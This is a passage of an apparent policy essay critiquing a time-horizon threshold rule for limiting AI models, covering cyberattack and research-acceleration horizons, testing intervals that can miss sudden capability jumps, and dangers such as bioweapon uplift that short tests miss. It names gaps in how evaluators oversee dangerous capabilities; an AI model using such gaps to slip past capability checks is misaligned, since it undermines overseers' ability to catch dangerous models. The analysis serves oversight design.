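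The rule makes the opposite error with Alder. Alder's horizon for AI research is only six hours, so the rule would allow a company to run tens of thousands of copies, which might double its pace of research. More frequent testing would catch the stronger models that resulted, but only if evaluators noticed the change of pace in time. METR's experience suggests they might notice it months late.

The rule might also forbid models that are already on sale. GPT-5.5 has completed a simulated 20-hour network attack, and stronger models have followed. With wide intervals, the rule forbids any model whose central estimate for attacks is above about 8 hours, so several current products would probably fail. Forbidding them would be right if the danger begins at 60 hours and the timing error could be as large as the margin assumes. If the danger begins at 600 hours, the rule would remove useful products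 for little gain, and people would stop taking it seriously.

Another weakness is that horizons can jump suddenly. The margin allows horizons to grow by a factor of 1.3 between tests, but the release of Claude Opus 4.6 alone doubled METR's estimate of the longest horizon. A model whose horizon doubled between tests could pass the danger level before anyone tested it again. Allowing for a doubling would lower the limits to 13 hours for attacks and 26 for research. A better remedy is to test more often when abilities change fastest during training, which requires the evaluators to work inside the company.

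The rule also does nothing about dangers that take little time. A model could give a novice the missing step in making a biological weapon in one short answer, and that ability would barely affect its time horizon. Biology needs its own tests, which measure how much further people get with the model's help than without it.
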